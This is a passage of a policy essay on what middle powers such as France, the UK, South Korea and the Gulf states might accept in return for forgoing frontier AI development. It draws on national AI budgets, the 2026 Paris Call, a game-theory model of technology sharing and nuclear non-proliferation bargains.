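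The UAE trains its own models, such as Falcon, but has put far more money into American ones. Its fund MGX was among the first four investors in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. Shares in a leading lab give the UAE part of the profits if that lab builds AGI, without the UAE having to build it first, but they would not protect the country if the US government cut off its access to the technology.

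| Programme | Amount | Main purpose | Compared with $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Budget package, 2026 | Over £700 million | Safety, biosecurity, start-ups | Under 0.2% |
| French investment pledges, 2025 | €109 billion, mostly private | Data centres | 24% |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion, plus computing time | Long-term research | 0.2% |
| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion, mostly private | Shared computing power | 6.5% |
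| Stargate UAE | About $50 billion at Leicht's prices | Hosting | 10% |
| Humain's 2030 target | About $100 billion at Leicht's prices | Hosting | 20% |

The amounts cover different periods and most of the large ones are plans, but the pattern is fairly clear. The sums approach frontier scale only where the money is private or the computing power is for sale. Governments' own spending on research is hundreds of times below that scale.

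### South Korea is trying harder

Of the four, South Korea has come closest to an official plan to keep up with the leaders. In 2025 its government started a contest to produce a national foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that others can build on. It chose five teams, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the best foreign models. In January 2026 the judges dropped the internet company Naver because its entry reused a component of a Chinese model instead of being trained entirely from scratch.

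South Korea's 2026 budget set aside 10.1 trillion won for AI, about $7 billion and roughly three times the previous year's figure. Nvidia also agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. Those chips are about 9% of the number in Leicht's plan, and the annual budget is about 6% of the plan's yearly cost. So even South Korea is paying to stay close behind the leaders, which is much cheaper than catching them. The 95% target could mean a short or long delay, depending on how quickly scores are rising.

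South Korea's behaviour is useful evidence about the other states. The country depends on the United States for defence and chips at least as heavily as Britain does, yet it announced its target openly. The US government seems not to have objected, perhaps because American companies profit when a follower buys their hardware.

Canada is also backing a national company. The news site BetaKit has reported that the government plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere.

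### Middle powers are coordinating on rules

The UK and Canada have talked about leading other middle powers on AI, but mostly on setting rules. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would check compliance and bring states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds. Canada, Germany and Australia signed (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The UK, France, Japan, India, the United States and China did not. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

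Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, visited Europe that month. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, linked the trip to the idea that middle powers must find a way round the United States. The September signatories roughly match Leicht's guess about who would found a joint frontier project, except that France is missing. But signing a statement on testing is much easier than paying for a laboratory.

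France hosted the next round on 9 November, when Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and they agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and Nichols count six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The Dutch list comes from a government that signed, so Britain probably did sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere also signed. Google and Meta did not, nor did the United States, China, the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

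The signatories promised to develop common methods for testing frontier models and to publish results that aren't sensitive. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage and promised whistleblowers safe channels. Companies promised to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut down models they control, including during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate".

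The Paris Call does not stop signatories from training models of any size, and it has no penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, and Nichols notes that nobody yet knows how it will be enforced. A state that signs keeps its full right to develop frontier AI, so its signature is not a sign that it would give up that right for a small payment. Signing does show that these governments take the dangers, including loss of control, seriously enough to name them.

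A month later, the French government held another Paris meeting, this time on industry. The Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026) is a separate document with a similar name. Eight European companies agreed there to work together on AI: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Mistral and ASML will develop European computing capacity for "cutting-edge AI models". BMW, Mistral and Siemens will build models for designing and testing vehicles, and BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan large centres for designing chips.

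Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion, an average of around €100 million each. Macron told the conference that Europe could win the race and wanted to, but the race he described seems to be mainly about using AI in industry. González (2026), in *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial*, reports that the leaders there presented Europe's industrial strength as its main advantage, while large companies asked for faster permits and more money for infrastructure.

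### Four explanations for the missing money

The price formula helps show what a government must believe if it chooses not to build. The calculations below use the same prize and cost as before and assume a four-year build time unless stated otherwise.

**The governments expect AGI to be far off.** This explains why they aren't hurrying, but not why they have no project at all. Even with a median of 15 years until AGI, the project is worth its cost unless the weighted prize is below about $600 billion, a quarter of the assumed figure. A government with long timelines and no project must therefore either be waiting to learn more, which the earlier calculations suggest is sensible, or see little value in having frontier AI of its own.

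There is some evidence that the French government expects long timelines. The French presidency said the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, which is less than 1% of the EU's economy. That is an ordinary industrial forecast for years in which many forecasters expect AGI. But it covers only a few projects, and a presidency promoting a summit has little reason to discuss more radical possibilities. Long timelines explain Britain's spending less well, because it is putting twice as much new money into the AI Security Institute as into the Sovereign AI Fund.

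The UK and France may think it is already too late to catch up. With a four-year build time, the project is worth starting unless the median forecast for AGI is less than 1.7 years away. That limit rises to about three years if France needs seven years to reach the frontier, and to 3.4 years if the UK needs eight. A British government that agreed with Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, and expected its own progress to be slow, could reasonably have given up on the current race. EFAI's founders may have made a similar judgement, since they are looking for the next kind of AI instead of trying to match the present one. Macron's confident speeches are weak evidence against this, because few presidents would announce that their country had lost.

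**They fear American retaliation.** This explanation is most plausible for the Gulf states, whose chips arrive under American licences. It could also explain why the Emiratis invest in American labs, which wins them goodwill in Washington. It's less convincing for France, which loudly promotes "sovereign AI" and has an American chipmaker as a partner in EFAI. South Korea's programme shows that a dependent ally can try to stay close to the frontier without being punished. Nobody has tested how Washington would react to an ally that tried to overtake American companies, or bought three million chips to do so.

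One explanation is that these states expect to buy access to frontier AI. Reliable access would reduce what they would gain from building their own and remove their reason to race. The British and Gulf programmes fit this explanation best. Britain pays to test and apply models that it expects others to build. The UAE hosts an American company's chips, which gives that company a reason to keep the UAE as a customer.

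The June cut-off should have weakened this expectation. In December von der Leyen said that "we have seen the United States and China restrict access to advanced technologies" and that Europe should invest where dependence is riskiest. Yet governments have announced only small sums since June. Perhaps getting access back within three weeks reassured them, or half a year is too short for budgets to change much.

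Cost may matter more than any of these beliefs. A finance ministry might refuse to pay for Leicht's project whatever it thought about AGI. But cost can't fully explain the behaviour of the Gulf states, which have the money and still choose to host and invest. American control over chips and an expectation of continued access probably best explain their choice. Britain seems most likely to be relying on buying access, with some worry about Washington. France's reasons are the hardest to infer, but long timelines combined with cost fit its behaviour better than a belief that the window is about to close.

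### Is relying on American labs a trap?

Europeans disagree about whether buying access is a good plan. Leicht and Ball advised middle powers to compete at adopting frontier AI, and Leicht develops that advice in his essay *Alliance Engine*. He proposes that American labs supply the models while Europe supplies factories, industrial data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax rules on industrial data. American companies also need sites for data centres that they can't build at home. Leicht expects that neither side could exploit the partnership, because each would need the other.

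In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) agrees that industrial AI is a promising path for Europe, but argues that whoever controls the technology once a model is integrated into a factory will take most of the value. She thinks Europe has already lost one round of this contest, and that integration would bring more dependence, "moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She wants Europe to build its own technology, starting with computing power. She also objects to the term "middle power", which she says casts Europe as a supplicant, and questions who funds the think tanks that use it.

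Economists call her main concern the hold-up problem. A carmaker can choose among several AI suppliers before it signs with one. Once it has rebuilt its production around that supplier, leaving is expensive and the supplier can raise its price. Leicht is right that the supplier would also lose from a quarrel, but a lab with thousands of customers can lose one carmaker fairly easily, whereas the carmaker might have to stop production.

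The June cut-off is another problem for Leicht's argument, because the US government, not Anthropic, ordered it. Mutual dependence between companies would restrain the government only if a cut-off also hurt American companies enough for them to protest. That might happen if much of American computing power were in Europe, but it has not happened yet.

Under Caffarra's alternative, Europe would still buy most of its chips from Nvidia or AMD and would need far more money than it has committed so far. The plan is cheaper than it sounds if she is right to doubt that frontier language models are the source of most future value, because European firms could then build good industrial systems on somewhat older models, as the eight companies in Paris partly intend to. If she is wrong, European factories would compete against rivals using better AI. The disagreement is therefore largely about how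 much more frontier models are worth than older ones, which a few years of data from factories could settle.

Either position would lower the payment a state would need to renounce frontier AI. Leicht and Ball's would do so because the state would have access to American models. If Caffarra is right that the frontier matters less than its promoters claim, a state gives up little by renouncing it, as long as it may keep building data centres and industrial models.

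### What would tell the explanations apart

All four explanations predict small budgets today, so the current figures can't separate them. They predict different reactions to new events.

| Explanation | AGI suddenly looks much closer | Washington credibly promises not to punish an allied frontier project | Washington cuts off allies for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long timelines | Spending jumps if officials change their minds | Little change | Spending on substitutes rises slowly |
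| Window already closed | No new project; more interest in treaties or a protector | Little change | States fall back on open models |
| Fear of retaliation | Officials want a project but still hold back | A project starts | States look for chips and partners outside the United States |
| Expecting to buy access | More contracts with American labs | Little change | A large national or joint programme starts |

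A mild version of the first event has already happened with AI progress in 2026. Patel and the AI Futures Project sharply shortened their timelines during the autumn, but the British and European announcements of October and December were still small. This fits slightly better with a closed window or an expectation of access than with long timelines, although officials may not have noticed the change or may have planned the announcements months earlier.

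An analyst can also look for preparations that a government wouldn't advertise, such as reserving large numbers of chips, approaching researchers at American labs directly, or talking with power companies about sites of a gigawatt or more with no commercial customer. EFAI's first hires and its choice of what to train will be an early signal. If its founders expand the computing allocation tenfold and start training large general-purpose models, they will have decided that there is still time to build frontier AI after all.

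## Deciding which states to pay and what to offer them

A state's price is the least it would accept, and a deal also needs a buyer willing to pay that much. The states with the lowest prices are often ones that nobody has a reason to pay. On short timelines, a state 12 years from the frontier would almost certainly finish too late, so it should ask nothing to give up its option to develop frontier AI, and its programme threatens nobody.

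Paying states closer to the frontier makes sense only if another frontier developer would do the buyer great damage. The four-year state in the price calculation asked for $125 billion on short timelines. It had a one-in-four chance of finishing before AGI and even odds that the project would work, so paying it would remove a one-in-eight chance of another frontier developer. That is worthwhile only if another developer would cost the buyer more than $1 trillion. The two-year state asked for $750 billion and had a one-in-four chance of success, so the damage would have to exceed $3 trillion. Washington might put the damage that high if the newcomer's entry would wreck a treaty with China, but probably not if it expects to race China anyway.

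### Trading technology for restraint

The buyer could also pay with technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a trade in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't making weapons. In the model, a leading state and a follower each hold a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries. Each period has four steps:

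1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability *ν*. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, which costs both states *λ*.
3. A discovery that goes beyond everything known so far has a probability *θ* of producing transformative AI (TAI), the model's equivalent of AGI. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be, and the race ends when somebody makes it.
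4. If the race isn't over, the state that is ahead may give the other some of its discoveries.

Each period, a discovery is worth *α* to the leader if only the leader has it, or *α*/2 to each state if both have it. The first state to reach TAI gains *τ* in every later period, and the other loses *κ*.

Under the deal, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them never changes. If either side cheats, both go back to racing for good. The leader keeps the discovery that produces TAI, so the follower gives up any chance of reaching TAI first. In return, it gets a growing stock of tested technology, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

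### How far behind the follower has to be

When ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far behind drops out of the race without any payment, because research isn't worth doing without a real chance at TAI. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If discoveries are worth somewhat more, the follower would carry on, but a leader that fears accidents enough will share technology to stop it, however far behind it is. One reason for a buyer to pay a state with no hope of winning is therefore that the state's experiments might hurt everyone.

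When discoveries are worth more still, the follower does research however far behind it is, and the leader shares only with a follower that might catch up. A deal may then be possible only when the gap is moderate, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, a new discovery has a 10% chance of bringing TAI, and losing the race is four times as bad as winning is good. At a gap of one discovery, the follower breaks the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At a gap of two, both sides keep the deal. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it expects to win anyway.

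A deal is possible in the middle range only if the stakes are high. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, the leader breaks the deal at every distance because it no longer has much to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any distance.

### Whether short timelines weaken the deal

A middle-distance deal also needs a low *θ*, meaning that TAI is probably many discoveries away. Changing only *θ* in the example shows how much this matters. The median wait is for the case where only the leader does research.

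| Chance that a new discovery brings TAI | Median wait for TAI | Gaps at which the follower keeps the deal | Gaps at which the leader keeps it | Deal possible at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34 periods | 1 or more | None | None |
| 10% (the original example) | 17 periods | 2 or more | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 8 periods | 3 or more | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 30% | 5 periods | 5 or more | 1 to 3 | None |

At 5%, the leader blocks a deal because TAI is so far off that avoiding a race isn't worth sharing its technology. If losing the race were twice as bad, a deal would again be possible at a gap of two. At 30%, the follower blocks a deal. The leader stops sharing technology when TAI arrives, so the follower would receive too little before then to make up for giving up its chance of winning. It accepts only when that chance is almost gone, and by then the leader has no reason to share. Some of these results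 hold only by small margins, especially at 5% and 20%, so the pattern matters more than the exact cut-offs.

In this example, short timelines do not weaken the follower's threat. The leader will share at a gap of three when *θ* is 20% or 30%, but not when it is 10%. However, the follower in the model can resume research in the next period at the leader's speed. China could come close to that, but a French government that caught the leader cheating would first have to find chips, electricity and staff. If that took four years and the median time to AGI was two, France would have only a 25% chance of finishing in time, before allowing for technical failure.

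So a middle power can maintain its threat only by keeping much of its programme, including a research team and data centres it can switch to training. A buyer who wants the programme gone can't easily agree to that.

Short timelines also make cheating more tempting. Stafford and Trager consider a version in which the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research. A deal can still survive if TAI is many periods away, or if failures are likely or damaging, because secret research then isn't worthwhile for the follower. When TAI is close, the follower has more to gain from a hidden programme, and the leader would want inspections before it shared anything.

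### Why a cash payment may unravel

Suppose the leader pays the follower a regular sum to do no research. The leader keeps making discoveries and the gap widens, so each year it has less to fear from a renewed race and will pay less. Eventually the follower may be so far behind that it wouldn't race even without the money, and the payments stop. The follower expects this and does better to start racing shortly before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that in turn and stops paying a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, back to the first, so the deal never starts.

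A single upfront payment fails for a different reason, because the follower can take the money and continue the race. Sharing technology avoids both problems because the gap between leader and follower stays the same, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing and the follower always has something to lose.

Stafford and Trager find that cash and technology both work under some conditions, and only cash works under others. Technology works and cash fails when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. The argument for offering technology instead of cash is therefore strongest on long timelines.

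On short timelines, a lump sum may be safer for the buyer than the model implies, because a middle power can't immediately resume racing. The four-year state's expected gain from its project was $125 billion. If each six months of delay adds $100 billion to the cost, as Leicht guesses, that gain disappears after seven and a half months, and the state then has no reason to break its promise. The two-year state's expected gain of $750 billion would take nearly four years to disappear, so a buyer should spread out its payments to that state.

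Countries that lead in AI may also refuse to share it. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models two countries that divide their resources between production and weapons, and finds that the leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology. AI is among the most general technologies. Letting a state use a model over the internet, without learning how it works, avoids that problem. But as with cash, the state's own ability to build models falls further behind every year.

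### What nuclear bargains paid

Nuclear history shows a similar middle range. In *Playing With Proliferation*, Volpe (2024) found that states threatening to build a bomb to win concessions from the United States did best with middling capability. A state with too little can't make its threat believable. In the 1970s South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a small weapons programme to win new security commitments, but the country couldn't produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The United States simply blocked its purchase of the technology for extracting plutonium.

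A state with too much capability struggles to make its promise of restraint believable. To get the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up almost two-thirds of its operating centrifuges and most of its enriched uranium, poured concrete into a reactor core and accepted intrusive inspections. Scientists, officers and politicians who had built careers on the programme fought the concessions. Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that a state is in the best position to bargain when it has just become able to make the material for a bomb and can still freeze the work with little sacrifice. He found the same pattern in South Korea, Japan and North Korea.

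Three well-known bargains show what states received at different distances.

Libya was the furthest from a bomb. It had bought centrifuge equipment and a weapon design, but its officials said nobody in the country was competent to judge the design. It renounced the programme in December 2003. Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* links the decision to decades of sanctions that had held back the economy, and to Libya's wish for normal relations. Libya's main reward was relief from existing penalties. President George W. Bush ended American economic sanctions in September 2004 and released frozen assets, according to Fox News' *FOX Facts*.

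North Korea was in the middle. Congressional Research Service (2002) estimated that it probably had enough plutonium for at least one weapon. In the 1994 Agreed Framework, it promised to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, according to the American non-profit NTI, it was to receive two power reactors by 2003, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was ready, and formal assurances against nuclear attack. The oil cost about $30 million in 1995 and later more than $100 million a year, and the US government had to secure the money annually. The deal collapsed in the early 2000s with the reactors unfinished, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

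Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow held the launch codes. In 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, American aid, and assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

States closer to a bomb did not always get larger rewards. Ukraine could not easily have used its warheads, but other countries cared a great deal about where they were. Libya's deal required few new concessions from Washington because the United States was mostly lifting penalties it had imposed. A buyer can't do the same with a state it isn't already punishing unless it first creates a penalty. Agreements that deny chips to outsiders create one, which a state can then escape by joining.

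What happens to a state after a deal matters as much as the deal's terms. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program, and in 2011 rebels overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, with the help of a NATO air campaign. Castelli, in *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*, argues that the great powers' wavering commitment to arms control has made other states less willing to disarm voluntarily. A government negotiating over AI would have good reason to ask what happens to it once it has nothing left to trade.

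The AI equivalent of being able to make plutonium is probably being able to train a large general-purpose model from scratch on computers the state controls. France and South Korea can do this on a modest scale, so they are probably the middle powers best placed to bargain, although Britain has more skilled people and the UAE has more sites for data centres. A promise of restraint would be harder to check than in the nuclear case, because a data centre running a bank's software today can train a model next month.

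Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Inducements* that payments to forgo sensitive nuclear technology are likely to work only at the earliest stage, before a country has built anything expensive to abandon. They might work on Saudi Arabia or Jordan, but not on Japan or South Korea. A buyer therefore does best by making offers early, even though a seller does best by waiting until its programme is halfway built. In AI, that favours offers to the Gulf states now over offers to France in 2029.

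### Offers to states far from the frontier

Vietnam's government would hardly sign for nothing, even though the price formula gives it a price of zero on short timelines. The formula counts only the programme that the state would lose, but signing also brings inspections, limits on local companies and the political damage of giving something up to a foreign power. A state far from the frontier also gets the added safety of a halt whether it joins or not, so it needs a benefit that only members receive.

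Vietnam has been asked to give up the right to a technology before. The Obama administration tried to make some nuclear cooperation agreements conditional on a promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The UAE and Taiwan accepted, but according to Volpe, Washington struggled to persuade Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, even though Vietnam and Jordan were newcomers to nuclear energy. A government can value the right to a technology even if it has no means of using it.

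Part of the reason is that states resent treaties with two classes of member. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a version of the NPT that only barred the spread of weapons, and many other governments objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. The scholar Dane Swango doubts that this was a real trade, since the United States also helped countries that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the United States intended, the guarantees were essential to getting the text accepted.

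Distant states also have specific complaints about AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, write that "sharing" can mean dependency, and that governments outside the rich world want control over AI as well as access to it. They point to poorer countries that supplied genetic material for medical research and then usually didn't get the resulting products. Wiaterek and Snoeij see India as a possible champion because American companies want access to its huge market. India could ask for the means to develop frontier systems as well as the right to use them, and an agreement to forgo frontier AI would withhold those means.

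A buyer should also check that the state doesn't already have what it is offering. Dennis and colleagues at GovAI list redundancy first among the problems with sharing AI's benefits, noting that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries. Far states tend to lack computing power, reliable electricity and internet connections, people who can adapt models to local needs, and any assurance that AI services will remain available. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines money, technology transfer and training with limits on dangerous capabilities in one scheme.

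Such offers need not cost much by the standards of frontier AI. Leicht's plan implies that an advanced chip costs a little under $100,000 once installed in a data centre. Giving 10,000 chips to each of 100 countries would cost a little under $100 billion, less than the four-year state would ask for on its own. Because chips are scarce, though, these million chips would have to be diverted from other buyers.

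Paying Vietnam would give the buyer very little protection against Vietnamese frontier AI, but it might prevent a foreign company from moving a banned training run there. The buyer would also get help tracking chips and a treaty that looks less like a private arrangement among rich states. Since the buyer is paying for cooperation that Vietnam has to keep supplying, a yearly benefit suits the purpose better than a lump sum for giving up the option of building frontier AI.

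Status costs less money but may be harder to grant. A council of only the United States and China would remind every other member of the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Seats that rotate among regions, and a review after a fixed number of years, would give far states some influence over rules that they can't yet break.

### Offers to near-frontier states

By forgoing frontier AI, France or South Korea would give up future income, some influence over how others use AI, and protection against being cut off from other countries' AI. An offer has to replace those things, and keep replacing them after the buyer has AGI and no longer needs the state's goodwill.

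| Offer | What it replaces | Main gap | How well it holds after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to models | Most everyday uses | The supplier can cut it off | Badly, unless the state holds its own copies |
| Hosting computing power in return for access | Everyday uses and some bargaining power | The host doesn't control the chip supply | For as long as the site is hard to replace |
| Share in a joint project | Income, influence and some protection | Slow and politically difficult | Well, if members hold the weights or a veto |
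| Security guarantee | Protection against attack and coercion | No income or technology | Only as well as the guarantor keeps its word |

Guaranteed access is the simplest offer. On short timelines, a guarantee might well be worth 20% of the prize, which is enough to bring the four-year state's price down to zero. But Washington cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's best models in June 2026, so a company can honor its contract only if its government allows it. Anything that stops the state from learning to build models also removes its ability to retaliate. The guarantee would be much stronger if the state kept working copies of the models on its own computers and the supplier replaced them on a fixed schedule. The leader would then have to trust the state to protect the weights from theft.

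In a compute-for-access deal, a state supplies land, power and permits for a foreign company's data centre and receives reserved capacity or priority use of the models. This gives the state leverage, because it can switch off the electricity if the company breaks its word. Stargate UAE, planned at 1 gigawatt, would draw about 18% of the power that Leicht's frontier project needs, so losing it would hurt OpenAI without crippling it. The leverage lasts roughly as long as the company would need to build a replacement, which is one to 3.6 years for a site that size. The host's position also weakens as its chips age, since Washington decides whether new ones arrive.

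A share in a joint project comes closest to replacing what a state gives up, because the state still takes part in frontier development. The treaty would prohibit separate national programmes and allow one that the members run together. On short timelines, a trusted right to a fifth of the prize would be enough for the four-year state, while the two-year state would need three-fifths. A project with several equal partners couldn't provide that much by dividing the prize, but part of the prize doesn't have to be divided, since protecting one country against a cut-off doesn't reduce the protection available to others.

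Ownership through shares that pay dividends, like the UAE's investment in Stargate, depends on a foreign company and its government honouring the shares. A copy of the weights, or a vote that can block deployment, is much harder to take away. Offering either is the largest concession for the leader, because it gives up power as well as money. It may also be too slow for short timelines, since governments would need years to agree on sites, security rules and voting rights.

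States that used the prospect of a nuclear bomb as a bargaining tool most often wanted security guarantees, and money was seldom their main demand. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) describes how Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea used that prospect to seek military help or defence commitments from Washington, while Japan used it to seek the return of Okinawa. West Germany eventually got a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. In 2023, after its president had publicly raised the possibility of a national bomb, South Korea won regular talks with Washington on nuclear matters, though some in Seoul thought this was too little in return.

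A guarantor with AGI would be better able to protect its allies but under less pressure to do so. The security assurances given to Ukraine had no troops or automatic response behind them. NATO's have lasted longer, partly because American soldiers are stationed in allied countries and because the alliance also serves American interests. A guarantee would suit Britain and South Korea, which already rely on the United States for defence, better than it would suit France, which has its own nuclear weapons. A guarantee doesn't replace lost income, so it works best alongside access to frontier AI.

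None of these promises is safe if the leader can break it without consequences once it has AGI. The best available protection is to deliver as much as possible beforehand. The state would keep chips installed on its own soil, power stations, copies of current models and money already in the bank even if the leader broke its promises, though these might lose value. If the leader expects AGI in two years and offers ten years of benefits, it could choose to withhold most of them once it has AGI.

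Based on these tests, a reasonable opening offer to France would be a share in a joint project, with copies of the model weights. South Korea might accept access to the models, a stronger defence commitment and a guaranteed market for its memory chips. The Gulf states have begun making compute-for-access deals and mainly need longer guarantees of chip supply. The UK's best developer belongs to Google, so the British government would be giving up the option of starting its own programme. It might value a formal role in testing models before release, with the power to delay them, more than money.

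### How existing proposals treat the two groups

The MIRI draft offers every state the same basic terms, easy access to chips in return for a low limit on training. Vietnam would gain because it has no models to shut down. France would get the same chips and no seat on the governing council, but it would have to end most of Mistral's work on new models. The draft argues that the United States and China would be stopping too, which removes much of the danger of falling behind. This would probably satisfy a government that feared superintelligence, but one that mainly wanted industry and independence would see a large loss and little compensation.

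*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement, led by middle powers, that would put pressure on states outside it. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to those states and restrict imports of their AI services, with penalties rising to full economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world output and 20% of world population. The EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than a quarter of world output but only about 9% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries, most of them far from the AI frontier. India could therefore ask a high price for joining, whatever its AI programme was worth.

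Dennis and colleagues set out the widest range of payments, but they focus mainly on low- and middle-income countries. They list France, Canada and the UAE among the places where companies are pursuing frontier capabilities, and so among the states that might one day become donors. Most thinking about compensation concerns the countries whose option to develop frontier AI is worth least, while a state such as France appears either as a future donor or as a country that should sign on the same terms as everyone else.

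### Common errors in setting the offer

Offering every state the same price would be a mistake. If every party to an agreement as large as the NPT received the $125 billion that the four-year state asks for, the bill would be about $24 trillion. A price low enough to pay everyone would be too low to persuade the states that matter most. But openly paying some members far more than others would reward the governments that came closest to doing what the agreement forbids. The nuclear powers handled this by offering everyone the same treaty articles and settling larger demands separately, as with Japan and West Germany. An AI agreement could likewise put common benefits in the treaty and make individual arrangements outside it.

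Buyers may also pay a state to give up frontier AI that it could never have built on its own, for example because its national model is only a fine-tuned version of an existing one or its data centres are under foreign control. Before paying, a buyer should ask who would have built the AI, with whose chips and whose permission. If an American company would have built it under an American licence, Washington can already stop the project. Payment may still make sense for other reasons, as it did for Ukraine, whose warheads worried people even though it couldn't launch them. In such cases, the buyer should pay for access to the site or help with inspections.

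Paying more capable states more encourages states to exaggerate their capabilities. On short timelines, the price of a permanent promise is $125 billion for a state four years from the frontier and about $384 billion for one three years away. A state four years away would gain about $259 billion by convincing a buyer that it was a year closer, many times the cost of an impressive announcement and a rented cluster. Volpe notes that Saudi officials have threatened for more than a decade to match Iran's nuclear programme but have taken few concrete steps to do so.

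A state's spending on AI is a better signal of its intentions than its speeches, but basing payments on spending encourages states to spend more. A buyer can limit this problem by measuring capability as of a date before the talks became public. Treaty negotiators choose past cut-off dates for the same reason. The buyer can also reward things that a state gains nothing by inflating, such as opening its data centres to inspectors or reporting every large shipment of chips.
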